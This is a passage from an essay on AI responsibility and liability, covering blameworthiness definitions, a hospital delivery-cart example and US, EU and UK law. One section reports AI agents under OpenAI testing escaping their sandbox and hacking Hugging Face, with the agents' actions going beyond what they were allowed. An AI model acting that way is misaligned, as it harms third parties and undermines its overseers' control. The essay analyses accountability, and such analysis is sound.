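The definitions also apply to people. Suppose the cart stays out of the sterile room if either the developer ships it with a lock on such rooms or the hospital marks the room on its map. If neither acts, each is passively blameworthy, because each could have prevented the breach alone. Neither is actively blameworthy, because the other could still have prevented it. Now suppose the lock works only on rooms that the hospital has marked, so both precautions are necessary. If neither acts, both are actively blameworthy, because each omission guaranteed the breach, even though neither party could have prevented it alone.

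Grandi and colleagues want planners to use these definitions before acting. In one example, several agents share a bin that needs emptying. An agent that judges each plan by its best possible outcome rates emptying the bin and doing nothing equally, because another agent might empty it. An agent that plans to avoid passive blame empties it. In another example, a childcare robot can't stop two children from taking each other's toys, but it can make sure it isn't to blame by never taking one itself, which is close to Nozick's side constraint.

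Checking whether a plan is blameworthy in either sense is PSPACE-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so an exact check could take too long for complicated plans. The model also assumes that all agents share the same values, have perfect information and know exactly what each action will do.

Those assumptions leave out the situation that worried Matthias. His responsibility gap concerns what people could have known, while the definitions depend on what an agent's plan can cause. If the developer had no way to predict that the cart would learn to cut through the alcove, the definitions could still make the developer blameworthy, which Matthias would call unfair. The definitions are useful for identifying everyone who could have prevented a harm, but someone then has to ask what each of them could reasonably have foreseen.

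### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language-model agents, not planners with a separate world model and cost function. OpenAI was measuring their hacking abilities and had loosened their usual safeguards for the test.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incident. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". Bessent also held "the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" responsible (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for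 Hugging Face Breach*).

Experts quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) disagreed about whether the agents did as they were asked. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thought they did, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He called the behaviour "rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but did not claim that the agents had developed malicious goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise described the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

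Both descriptions can be right. The agents may have pursued the task they were given, while the people who gave it assumed limits that the agents did not follow. If so, the incident supports LeCun's view that people were at fault, but not his proposal to build agents that can only fulfil their goals. Such an agent would also break into another company if that served its goal and no guardrail prevented it. The incident does not count against his guardrails either, since the agents had none of the kind he proposes.

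The Hugging Face break-in doesn't look like a responsibility gap either. OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the monitoring. It had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July. It later accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI may not have foreseen this particular break-in, but it had reason to expect that its agents might leave the test environment.

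Some critics worry that describing the agents in human terms distracts from OpenAI's accountability. Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts the concern but defends such metaphors because they help non-specialists understand the danger. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes the more important point that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. LeCun recommends better sandboxes, and OpenAI has promised more isolated ones. It has also promised stricter alignment requirements and more monitoring, which make sense if a sandbox might fail again.

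A court is unlikely to rule on the dispute between Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue and instead asked for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

### The law in December 2026

US officials want lawsuits to keep AI companies careful, but the law may not cover every case. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, and that it is unclear whether the builder or the business using the agent would be liable. The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. A bill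 by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so of the two, only the Trahan draft would cover Matthias's case, in which nobody was careless.

The European Union has already chosen liability without fault for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured patient must prove that the cart was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the evidence makes it likely. Courts must also consider the product's ability to keep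 learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

For such products, the law largely closes the gap in compensation, though it may not close the gap in blame. It does not cover every case. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. A cart that works as promised may not count as defective if the hospital misuses it.

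The EU's AI Act divides duties according to a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The deployer, here the hospital, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Because the provider writes the purpose, it has considerable power over who answers for what. But writing "never press the urgent button in a busy corridor" doesn't free it from managing that risk, since nurses will foreseeably do so. Many of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November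 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, potentially until December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. A company that wants approval for a self-driving car must put forward an entity that answers to regulators for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for its driving, but keeps duties such as insuring it. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays victims' civil claims and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

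The Act also limits the choice of objective. It requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and an approved car must have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A function designed to roll past stop signs would presumably fail that test. But the Act doesn't say how engineers should measure an "acceptably low" risk, so they and the regulators who check their work still make part of the choice. The immunity would not have helped the Tesla drivers, who had to supervise their cars at all times.

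### Replaying the accident

When a planner has an explicit cost function, investigators can test one part of the dispute by rerunning the decision with one person's choice changed at a time. For the cart that hit a patient after the nurse pressed the urgent button, the reruns give the following totals.

| Change | Who could have made it | Route A | Route B | Cart takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 240 s | 270 s | A |
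| Button not pressed | Nurse | 120 s | 90 s | B |
| A bump counts as 1,200 seconds | Developer | 300 s | 270 s | B |
| 5% limit on risk | Hospital or legislator | Ruled out | 270 s | B |

Any one of these changes would have prevented the accident, so everyone in the table could have stopped it. Investigators would then need to find out what each person knew. If the button was labelled "faster" and the developer had measured the 10% risk, the developer bears much more responsibility than the nurse. To establish this, investigators need a record of who set each number, when, and with what information. Such an investigation is harder with language-model agents, which usually have no separate cost function to edit and may act differently when someone repeats the same test.

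Independent panels could examine a few hundred accidents with such records and count those in which everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the harm. If they found almost none, Matthias's gap would be rare and ordinary negligence law could handle most cases. If they found many, victims would need compensation that doesn't depend on finding someone at fault.

Accident counts can't settle who ought to choose the objective, but a hospital can find out how much the disagreement matters. It can have nurses, patients and the developer each set the penalty for a bump, in seconds, using the different procedures that Gabriel discusses. For an ordinary delivery, the cart takes route B if the penalty is more than 300 seconds. If the nurses chose 400 and the patients 4,000, the cart would take route B either way. For an urgent delivery, the threshold is 900 seconds, so the two penalties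 would give different routes and the hospital would have to choose between them.
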